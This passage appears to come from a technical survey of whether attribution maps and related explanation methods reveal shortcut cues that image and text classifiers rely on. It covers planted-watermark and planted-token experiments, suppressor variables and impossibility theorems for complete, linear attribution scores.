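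Adebayo and colleagues used the planted cues and six parts of the hand that radiologists examine to judge a child's age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. A radiologist marked 325 images for each concept, and the researchers repeated step 3 a hundred times to exclude directions that arise by chance.

Testing for the planted cues with TCAV showed which networks relied on the tag or the stripe, but not which relied on the blur. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the maps, because normal networks did not appear to depend on the planted cues. But it did not reveal cues that nobody had tested for. A statistical test on the scores for the six medical concepts could not tell the spurious networks from the normal ones. TCAV is therefore more like a gentle intervention on a feature the developer has already named than a search for unknown features.

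The third type of explanation, *influence functions*, ranks training images by how much the network's error on a test image would change if each one were given more weight. When the network relied on the tag and the test image had one, more of the top-ranked training images had tags. But more of them also belonged to the correct class, which a developer would normally take as a good sign. The researchers warn that this common measure, the share of top-ranked images in the correct class, can give false confidence in a spurious network.

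### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told a random half of the groups that the network might rely on planted cues. The table gives the median ratings.

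| | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been warned about the possible cues did not conclusively reject the spurious network with any of the methods. Their median rating was 3, the midpoint of the scale. This was significantly lower than the control group's 4, so the explanations made people somewhat more cautious. Influential images made them equally cautious about the normal network, so that method did not help them choose between the two. Among people who had been warned, only the TCAV users rejected the spurious network, with a median rating of 2.

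The study probably understates what an expert could do. Of the 200 participants, 30 were machine learning researchers and 21 were practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. But even SmoothGrad users who knew what to look for did not reject the spurious network. In the wolf-and-husky study, most of the graduate students who saw LIME explanations mentioned the snow, but they had also seen two of the classifier's mistakes that pointed to it.

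### Whether maps contain a signal that people miss

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that researchers could not answer the question with the similarity measures. They generated heatmaps of noise, which contain no information about a network, and got SSIM values of 0.965 for the known cue and 0.996 for the unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM close to zero for noise. The constant *C* in the SSIM formula could explain the difference, because any two maps score close to 1 if *C* is large compared with the variation in the maps. In that case, SSIM values from two studies are comparable only if the researchers scaled their maps in the same way.

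Cardozo and colleagues used a prediction task instead of comparing maps. They trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a network that relied on the cue. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 for every type of explanation.

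The idea comes from information theory. Half of the explanations come from each kind of network, so an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. How much an explanation reduces that uncertainty depends on how much the two groups of explanations overlap. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* D measures this, from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups with no overlap. The average loss of the second classifier, in bits, is

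loss = 1 − D + (shortfall of the classifier from the best possible one)

If the shortfall were zero, the loss would reveal D exactly. Since it rarely was, the researchers report accuracy.

The experiments used small computer-generated pictures of flat and three-dimensional shapes, with a square in the corner, a vertical stripe or random noise as the cue. The table gives the accuracies for Integrated Gradients, for a method that finds influential training images, and for a method that extracts concepts.

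| Pictures and cue | Integrated Gradients | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Solid shapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| Solid shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Solid shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The spurious networks were almost always identifiable from heatmaps of the solid shapes, even for pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. People can see nothing unusual in these maps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain much information about a shortcut in a form people cannot perceive.

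Their result is compatible with the user study, which tested what people notice, but it does not give developers a working detector. The second classifier learned from 70 networks with exactly the cue it later had to find, so the cue was unknown only in the sense that the pictures did not show it. Using the method on a new collection would require many networks known to rely on the same cue. The classifier may also respond to side effects of training on altered pictures. For example, networks that learned from noisy images may have smoother gradients whether or not they rely on the noise.

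Other researchers have tried to extract such a signal by combining maps over a whole collection. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests statistically whether the rankings of three models differ. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the saliency scores for each kind of object or region in the images. On pictures with planted shortcuts, the resulting tables revealed the shortcut even when only a small fraction of the pictures contained it. Sorting the maps into groups seems less dependable. Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy, the method that had exposed the aeroplane borders, to collections with strong planted correlations and found that it struggled with complex features and with very few counterexamples to the shortcut.

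### Labels that only the cue can predict

Zhou and colleagues established reliance on the cue in another way, by making everything else in the picture useless for predicting the label. Before adding the cue, they kept each picture's label with probability *r* and otherwise switched it to the other of two classes. The expected accuracy of a classifier that ignores the cue is then at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.5, the original picture contains no information about the label, and the limit is 50%. A network that ignores the cue could exceed this by luck, but its chance of labelling at least 190 of 200 test pictures correctly is less than one in 10⁴³.

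They trained 100 networks on pairs of bird species that are easy to confuse. Each network got a different random combination of species and alteration: a blur, a change of brightness, a shift of colour, pixel noise or a watermark, applied to part of every picture in one class. Seventy networks reached more than 95% accuracy and therefore had to rely on the altered region. For these the researchers measured what share of the map fell inside the region:

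attribution share = sum of |scoreᵢ| inside the region / sum of |scoreᵢ| over the whole picture

The share of a map's scores that falls on the altered regions should be close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the altered regions covered 40% of the picture on average, so a map that spread its scores evenly would have reached 40%. LIME, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did worse than SHAP. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the cue, this share rose consistently only in SHAP's maps of watermarks. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although developers need most help with the faint ones. Serena Booth, one of the researchers, pointed out in MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* that a network might even use an image's resolution, which people may not see.

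A network can also rely on the absence of a cue. If only one class has a watermark, an empty corner is good evidence for the other class, so a correct map of a picture without the watermark should highlight that corner. Zhou and colleagues counted such highlighting as correct but found that the maps usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME and SHAP can cover a watermark but cannot add one.

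Grad-CAM may be better at revealing planted shortcuts. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on pictures in which a white square in the corner marked automobiles. The network reached 98.0% accuracy with the square and 63.0% without it. On pictures with the square, the highest point of the map lay on the corner 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, it still lay there 56% of the time for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM.

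Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested cues that resemble real flaws in chest X-rays: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines and a slanting obstruction. They added a cue to between 0 and 100% of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. They judged each method only on images whose prediction switched when they added or removed the cue, and measured how much of the cue lay in the top 10% of the map's pixels. SHAP did excellently on the tag but poorly on the lines. It scores whole patches of the image, and a patch can cover a small tag completely but not a long thin line. Guided Backpropagation gave the cue similar scores whether or not the network relied on it. The group's own Attri-Net, a network with built-in maps, gave the most even results.

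### Shortcut words in text

Attribution for text scores each word or part of a word, called a *token*. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted nonsense tokens in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token indicated the label. In another, a token mattered only if a certain second token also appeared. In the third, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which is labelled negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea".

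The researchers verified that the classifiers had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, classifiers trained with it were at least 99.7% accurate, compared with 50% for classifiers trained on the original texts. The researchers also put single tokens from the two-token shortcuts into other training texts without changing the labels, so that a nonsense word alone would be familiar to the classifier. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely fell.

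They then measured the share of shortcut tokens among the top-ranked tokens, where 1 is perfect. The table gives this share for short film reviews with the ordered pair. The LSTM is an older type of network than BERT and reads text one word at a time.

| | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder word as baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 |
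| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The best method for one network was the worst or nearly the worst for the other. Results also depended on details such as how the user reduces a token's gradient vector to one score. For BERT, the vector's L2 norm worked very well, while its mean gave only about 0.4. Integrated Gradients on BERT gave 0.71 with the placeholder word as the baseline and 0.31 with an all-zero baseline. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm of the gradient for finding simple shortcut words in BERT, but a developer needs to repeat the test before applying this recommendation to a new type of network.

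Some networks for text also compute *attention weights*, which determine how much each word contributes to an internal summary, and many people read them as explanations. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network learned to predict the labels with more than 97% accuracy. Articles were the only words related to the labels, and they made up 7.9% of the words, but they received an average of only 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs.

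*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) reports a better result with a method built for the purpose. The study planted actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews, then changed a language model's internal activations to find which parts of the model carried the effect. Attributions computed from those parts separated the shortcut names from other words better than the usual methods did.

Planted cues can also test explanations of models that combine images with text. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much of a prediction comes from the image, the text or both together, and flags predictions with an unusual balance. When researchers planted a hospital token in medical images, the larger share shifted from the text (71.7%) to the image (77.7%). At one setting, the method flagged 81.0% of the predictions that followed a planted line of text, with false alarms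 on 4.4% of normal cases in one collection and 6.7% in another. The test groups had only 10 to 15 inputs each, and the researchers kept only shortcut cases in which the model had verifiably followed the cue.

### How the experiments establish the right answer

The spurious score is an insertion test repeated over many images. Bastings and colleagues verified that their models relied on the planted shortcuts by inserting tokens into texts, and Sun and colleagues did so by adding and removing tags. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a small image collection and then pasted it onto test pictures of ships. The more often the patch had appeared in training, the more of these ships the network classified as dogs, and the more of the attribution map's top pixels lay on the patch. Zhou and colleagues rely more on an argument about accuracy, but they also add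 the cue to test pictures to see whether the network follows it.

In each case, the researchers used an intervention to decide what the network relied on, and judged the maps by whether they agreed with the result. A developer who can name the cue can use an intervention to test the real classifier in the same way. Maps are needed when nobody has named a cue, but Adebayo and colleagues' participants failed in that situation.

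The insertion test also doesn't fully determine what a correct attribution map should show. A spurious score of 0.9 means that adding the tag moves nine images in ten into the tag's class, but the network may still use the bones. Yet the ideal map in that study marks only the tag. For the classifier min(1, *h* + *w*), Integrated Gradients correctly splits the score between the horse and the watermark, but a comparison with a map that marks only the watermark would penalise it.

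The random labels in the bird experiment avoid this problem, because only the cue predicts the answer. But the resulting classifier has no valid features to learn, whereas a real one usually combines them with a shortcut. Sun and colleagues did not penalise highlights outside the cue. With that measure alone, a method that highlighted every tag would get a perfect score, so they also needed networks trained without the cue, for which a good method should give the tag a score near zero. But those networks never saw a tag in training. A stricter control is a network trained on pictures in which the tag is common but does not predict the class, as in *Feature salience* (2026), an experiment with watermarked photographs of cats and dogs.

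## Attribution to watermarks that do not predict the class

Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe ran this stricter control in *Feature salience*. If attribution maps reveal shortcuts, a watermark should stand out much more in the maps of networks trained on images where it predicted the class than in those of networks trained on images where it did not.

### Three versions of the same photographs

The researchers collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and shrank them to 128 × 128 pixels. The watermark was a light, translucent logo with a line of text near the top of the picture, and it covered about 12% of the pixels. They made three versions of the collection:

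- In the class-tied version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- In the plain version, no picture had it.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. They then tested every network on held-out pictures of all three kinds. The table gives the average AUC.

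| Trained on | Tested on class-tied | Tested on balanced | Tested on plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Plain | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The three test sets contain the same photographs and differ only in which ones have the watermark, so comparing the scores in a row is an interventional test of the watermark. The class-tied networks relied on it, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the class. They must have used the animals as well, because the watermark alone would give an AUC of only 0.80 on the class-tied pictures. The balanced networks scored about the same on all three sets.

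The plain networks were trained without watermarks, but the watermark affected them too. They lost about five points on the class-tied pictures and less than three on the balanced ones. Most of the watermarked pictures in the class-tied set show dogs, so the larger loss there suggests that the watermark tended to push these networks toward predicting "cat".

### The highlight on the watermark

The researchers made a watermarked copy of every plain test picture and computed maps of both copies for every network. They used Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and three other methods. Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP scores by averaging gradients. αβ-LRP is a version of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Deconvolution is a relative of Guided Backpropagation that passes back only positive signals. They took the absolute value of every score and calculated

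relative importance = (average score of the watermark's pixels) / (average score of all the pixels)

A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels got no more importance than the rest of the picture. The table gives the averages for the watermarked pictures.

| | Class-tied networks | Balanced networks | Plain networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
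| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| ε-LRP | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| αβ-LRP | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

In the same pictures without the watermark, the values were between 1.0 and 1.2. The watermark therefore received extra importance in all three groups, often close to double the average. Its importance was only slightly higher for the class-tied networks, which used it as a cue, than for the balanced networks, and it was highest for the plain networks. An edge detector gave the watermark 1.7. *XAI-TRIS* (2024), an earlier benchmark from the same research group, had already found that popular attribution methods often do no better than edge detectors.

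Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (ε-LRP) of the variation. Training the network on class-tied rather than balanced pictures explained only 2% to 3%.

The second figure understates the effect of training on the maps a little, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and training could hardly affect the map of a watermark that wasn't there. The published averages and standard errors imply that the figure would be roughly 10% to 20% for watermarked pictures alone. Even so, a developer who has only one map could not tell the two kinds of network apart. With Integrated Gradients, their averages differ by about 0.17, while the value typically varies by more than 0.2 from one picture to the next. These values are averaged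 over five networks, so the maps of a single network would probably vary more.

The maps also failed to reveal the shortcut in pictures without the watermark. The watermark was always in the same place, so for the class-tied networks an empty spot there was as good a clue to "cat" as the watermark was to "dog". But the maps gave that spot about as little importance for these networks as for the others. The researchers got similar results when they put the watermark in random places.

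Taking absolute values is a more serious problem for the comparison. Suppose half of the watermark's pixels score +3 and the other half −3. The scores cancel, so the watermark as a whole neither raises nor lowers the class score, but its average absolute score is 3. This could happen in a balanced network, while in a class-tied network most of the pixels might count towards "dog". A signed measure might therefore separate the groups better. In the randomisation tests, the signs could change completely while the sizes stayed similar. Clark and colleagues wanted a general measure of importance that did not depend on the class, and their results apply most directly to heatmaps drawn in a single colour.

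### Inverted colours

In the usual encoding, 0 is the darkest value of a colour and 1 is the brightest, so a light watermark raises the numbers under it. The researchers also trained networks on the same pictures with the scale reversed, which does not change what the pictures show. These networks did about as well as the earlier ones. The AUC of the class-tied networks again fell, from 0.92 to 0.78, when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

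However, Gradient SHAP and ε-LRP now gave the watermark's pixels less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the class-tied and balanced networks and showed no clear change for the plain ones. Deconvolution and αβ-LRP still gave those pixels more importance when the watermark was present.

The formulas explain most of this. With a zero baseline, which the researchers used, Gradient SHAP, Integrated Gradients and ε-LRP all multiply a gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and a gradient of 2, so their product is 1.8. On the reversed scale, the pixel's value is 0.1 and an equivalent network's gradient is −2, so the product is −0.2. The size of the score has fallen to a ninth, although the picture and the way the network classifies it are the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),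 a survey of interpretability research, lists sensitivity to harmless changes of this kind among the known weaknesses of some attribution methods.

The difference between the two Integrated Gradients maps is partly defensible, because a baseline of zero means black on the usual scale and white on the reversed one. The maps therefore compare the photograph with different reference images. A light watermark differs much more from black than from white, so both maps may be correct relative to their own baselines.

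The reversal also complicates the paper's main conclusion that the salience of image structures, meaning how much they stand out, drives attribution. The watermark is equally conspicuous to a person in both encodings. Gradient SHAP, Integrated Gradients and ε-LRP therefore seem to respond mostly to large pixel values, whereas Deconvolution and αβ-LRP behave more like edge detectors. A developer would need to correct these two faults in different ways.

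### A shortcut without a location

The second experiment used a cue spread over the whole photograph, which an ordinary heatmap does not show well. The researchers took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-tied version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In a third version, all the photographs had the same distribution of lightness.

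The class-tied networks relied heavily on lightness. Their AUC was 0.97 on pictures of the same kind but only 0.64 on the balanced ones. The balanced networks stayed at about 0.89 on all three test sets.

The researchers then measured how much importance each map gave to the lightness values compared with the average of the three channels. For every method except Deconvolution, this relative importance depended on the test picture, and was higher for brightened pictures and lower for darkened ones in all three groups of networks. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, it should instead have been highest for the class-tied networks. A darkened picture has smaller lightness values, so the multiplication by the input probably accounts for much of this pattern too.

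Deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures than in normal ones, but only for the class-tied networks, as one would want. In the watermark experiment, however, it highlighted the watermark for every group, so its success with lightness is not a good reason to rely on it elsewhere.

### Suppressors

A map that highlights the watermark for a balanced network may still be accurate about the network. The watermark did not predict the class in the balanced pictures, but it may have covered something that did, such as a dog's ear. To recover the ear, a network would have to estimate how much the watermark brightened it and subtract that amount. A feature that has no association with the label but helps a model remove noise from another feature is called a *suppressor*.

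In a medical example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. Suppose the reading is 130. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for a diabetic one, so the patient probably has diabetes. After 110 grams, the expected readings are 129 and 169, so the patient is probably healthy. Knowing what the patient ate helps with the diagnosis, even though people with and without diabetes eat the same breakfasts in this example.

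Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score because, for the same glucose reading, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Someone who didn't know how the features were related could conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a simpler example. The label *z* is 1 or −1, and a model receives two numbers:

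x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = noise

The inputs *x₁* and *x₂* contain the same noise. *x₂* alone is useless for predicting *z*, but the model *x₁* − *x₂* recovers *z* exactly. Starting from *z* = 1 and noise of 0.7, the table shows what happens when we change only the input *x₂* and when we change the noise itself.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Output, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Only the input x₂ changed to 2 | 1.7 | 2 | −0.3 |
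| The noise itself changed to 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The intervention on *x₂* changes the output and even gives the wrong class, so the model relies on *x₂*. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline correctly reflects this, giving *x₁* a score of 1.7 and *x₂* a score of −0.7. But if the noise itself changes, both inputs change together and the output stays the same, so the model relies on *x₂* to keep the noise from affecting its answer.

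Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, draw the same distinction between the real features of an object and the numbers fed into an algorithm. They argue that a feature's importance should be the effect of changing its number while leaving the other inputs alone, which would make *x₂* important.

Wilming and colleagues showed that the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score when the noise in the two features is only partly the same. The suppressor can even get the larger weight. If the noise in *x₁* is three times as large as in *x₂* and the correlation between them is 0.8, the best model's weight on *x₂* is 2.4 times its weight on *x₁*.

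Some interventions also make the suppressor look important. Wilming and colleagues considered removing a feature from the model and shuffling its values among the examples, and both make the predictions worse when the feature is *x₂*. Such tests are often used to check attribution maps, and a map that marks a suppressor will pass them because both the map and the tests measure the model's reliance on a feature.

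### Whether a map should show reliance or informativeness

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a map that shows only reliance is of little use for finding shortcuts. They propose that attribution methods should have the *statistical association property*:

if a method gives feature xⱼ a nonzero importance, then xⱼ is statistically associated with the label

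Most popular methods lack this property, as the suppressor example shows. Haufe and colleagues describe what can go wrong in practice. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, and a doctor who saw age highlighted might wrongly conclude that the disease depends on it. A hiring model might put a weight on an applicant's sex to remove its influence from another feature, and removing sex from the model could then make it less fair.

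Taken literally, the property is too strict. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time. Neither switch alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it, so any useful map should credit both. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use a similar rule, with noise in the two useful features and a third feature containing only the noise. LIME, SHAP and the gradient gave the third feature considerable importance. Their method, PatternLocal, gave it almost none and still credited the two useful features, although neither is associated with the label on its own. Martin and Haufe also accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough.

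PatternLocal builds on an older method, Pattern, which scores a feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output over the data. In the example with *z* and the noise, the output equals *z*, so Pattern gives *x₁* a score of 1 and the suppressor *x₂* a score of 0. But Pattern can also give a positive score to a feature the model never uses. If watermarks appear mostly on horse pictures and a classifier uses only the horse, its output will still correlate with the watermark, and Pattern will give the watermark a positive score. A developer looking for Clever Hans predictions would then wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the watermark.

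*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem with two versions of SHAP, using a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. One version fills in missing features independently of the known ones, and it gave body mass index no importance because the model did not use it. The other fills in values that are likely given the known features, and it gave body mass index some importance because body mass index is correlated with waist size.

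Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on the purpose. When they changed loan applicants' features in order of importance, the first version's ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. When they looked for the 40 of 1,000 genes that determined a simulated drug response, the second version found more of them. Looking for a shortcut in a classifier is more like the loan case, because the developer wants to know what that classifier does. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses.

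A Clever Hans prediction requires both reliance on a cue and an association between the cue and the label. Of the two, the association is easier to establish without a map, because once someone has noticed a watermark, they can count how many pictures of each class have it. In the balanced collection, the count would show at once that the watermark could not be a shortcut, so a developer could quickly rule out a highlighted suppressor. But a map that highlights everything bright or sharp-edged gives little help in deciding which features to count.

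### How far the result reaches

If the maps are meant to show reliance, the networks trained on plain pictures are poor evidence against them. These networks' AUC fell by five points on the class-tied pictures, so the watermark affected their outputs and should have some importance in their maps. The comparison between the class-tied and balanced networks is much stronger evidence against the maps. The watermark changed the class-tied networks' performance a great deal and the balanced networks' hardly at all, yet its Integrated Gradients values were similar, at 1.8 and 1.7 respectively.

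Even after this comparison, the maps' attribution to the watermark may be justified. A balanced network that subtracts the watermark relies on the watermark's pixels, just as the model above relies on the input *x₂*. Its output may still stay the same when a watermark is pasted on, because pasting changes those pixels and the look of whatever lies beneath them together, as in the last row of the table. The AUC cannot distinguish balanced networks that subtract the watermark from those that ignore it. It also depends only on how a network ranks the pictures, so individual class scores could have changed without altering the ranking much.

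Clark and colleagues made a watermarked copy of every test picture, so they could have checked the maps more directly. For each picture, they could have compared the change in class score when the watermark was added with the map's score for the watermark, sign included. A good method should give the watermark a large positive score for "dog" when adding it raises the model's "dog" score a lot. They instead compared average importance with AUC over whole test sets, which shows that the maps fail to separate the groups but not how often they are wrong about a single prediction.

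The researchers name several limits of their study. They used one standard network design in each experiment and left the attribution methods at their default settings, so other designs or settings might give better results. They also did not control the rest of the picture, and the cat or dog may have received at least as much importance as the watermark. The networks were small by current standards, and an AUC of 0.90 is modest for telling cats from dogs. A network that recognised the animals more reliably might be less affected by an unfamiliar logo.

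The study of the horse photographs is a partial counterexample. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave two classifiers the same pictures and found the source tag highlighted for only one of them. The different LRP rules may explain the contrast, but a visible tag evidently does not dominate every LRP map.

Stefan Haufe is an author of the watermark study and of most of the papers on suppressors. Two of these papers cite the watermark result to support their argument, so they do not independently confirm it. The mathematics of suppressors does not depend on its authorship, and Klaus-Robert Müller, who helped develop LRP, was an author of a 2022 paper that set out the association requirement. The claim that salience matters more than what a network has learned rests on the experiments, and it needs a test by another group, with other networks and with the signs kept.

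## What has been proved about attribution scores

The watermark experiment tested five attribution methods on one kind of network, and a better method might succeed where those five failed. A mathematical proof can cover every method with a given property, including methods not yet invented. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) gives such a proof for methods with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. It shows that for several common questions about a model, a test that uses only scores from such methods can do no better than guessing.

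### Completeness, linearity and the test

Completeness, as with Integrated Gradients, means that the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), the gap from the baseline output.

*Linearity* concerns models that combine other models. If we multiply the output of a model *g* by a number λ and add it to the output of a model *f*, the score φᵢ of each feature *i* combines in the same way:

φᵢ(f + λg) = φᵢ(f) + λ × φᵢ(g)

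Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution map as a *hypothesis test*. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the class score responds when one feature of a particular input changes a little. The test looks at the attribution scores and reports "responds" or "does not respond". Two numbers describe its quality:

- *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all the models that do respond, that the test reports a response.
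- *Specificity* is the lowest probability, over all the models that do not respond, that the test reports no response.

A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1, which add up to 2. Someone who ignores the scores and reports "responds" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks are, then for any test that uses only complete and linear scores

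sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Bilodeau and colleagues derive similar limits for identifying spurious features, the task closest to finding a shortcut. They also derive them for *recourse*, working out what a person could change to get a different decision.

### Three models with the same score

A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. There is only one feature to receive the credit, so completeness forces its score to be *f*(1) − *f*(0), whichever method computes it. Consider three models:

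- The straight model is *f*(*t*) = *t*.
- The flat-topped model rises with slope 2 until it reaches 1 at *t* = 0.5, then stays at 1.
- The peaked model rises with slope 4 until it reaches 2 at *t* = 0.5, then falls with slope −2.

| | Straight | Flat-topped | Peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
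| Output when the feature drops to 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 |

The straight model responds to the small change and the flat-topped model does not. Both have the same score, so a test that uses only the score outputs "responds" with the same probability *p* for each. The test is therefore correct with probability *p* on the straight model and 1 − *p* on the flat-topped model, so its sensitivity is at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*.

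The sign of a score can also be misleading. In the peaked model, the feature has a positive score, but raising the feature slightly would lower the output.

With many features, completeness fixes only the total, and linearity does the rest of the work. Take any network whose inputs include a feature *t* with baseline 0 and value 1, and add this function to its output:

b(t) = 10 × ReLU(t − 0.8) − 20 × ReLU(t − 0.9)

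The function *b* is 0 up to *t* = 0.8, rises to 1 at 0.9 and returns to 0 at 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give every feature a score of 0 for *b*, because *b* depends only on *t* and its output is the same at the baseline and the input. By linearity, the enlarged network has the same attribution map for this input as the original. But when *t* drops from 1 to 0.9, the enlarged network's output is 1 higher than the original's. This takes only two extra units, so the class of models doesn't need to be very rich.

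The plain gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes the three one-feature models because their slopes at the input are 1, 0 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly answers questions about the model's local behaviour if the changes to the input are small enough. A zero gradient on a flat stretch is the right answer to whether fading a watermark slightly would matter, although it looked like a defect when the question was how much the watermark contributed to the score.

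The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy both requirements, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Some researchers have responded by dropping the theorem's requirements. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method that deliberately does not satisfy completeness and linearity, and cites the theorem as a main motivation. Guided Backpropagation is not complete either. The theorem does not apply to methods that fail its requirements, but that is not evidence that their scores are right.

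### The question that the score answers exactly

Replacing the feature with its baseline value lowers the output of all three one-feature models from 1 to 0, and the score of 1 equals the size of that drop.

The same holds for any number of features if they do not interact, meaning that the model is a sum of functions of one feature each:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove the one-feature step for every method that is complete and gives a score of 0 to features the model ignores. Such a method must give *gᵢ* a score of *gᵢ*(*xᵢ*) − *gᵢ*(*x′ᵢ*) on feature *i* and 0 on every other feature. Linearity then allows us to add up the pieces:

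φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

If a classifier's "horse" score were the sum of separate contributions from the horse and the watermark, the watermark's attribution score would equal the result of a deletion test, so nobody would have to edit the photograph.

The condition is demanding. The classifier min(1, *h* + *w*) violates it, and Integrated Gradients gives the watermark 0.5 although deleting the watermark changes nothing. Individual pixels violate it even more, since a classifier recognises a letter by how its pixels combine. The condition is more plausible if the user groups the pixels of the watermark into one feature. But the map can't show whether the watermark interacts with the horse. To find out, one has to run the model on four versions of the picture and compute

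f(both) − f(horse only) − f(watermark only) + f(neither)

which is 0 when there is no interaction. For min(1, *h* + *w*) it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A developer who has these four outputs already has the result of the deletion test.

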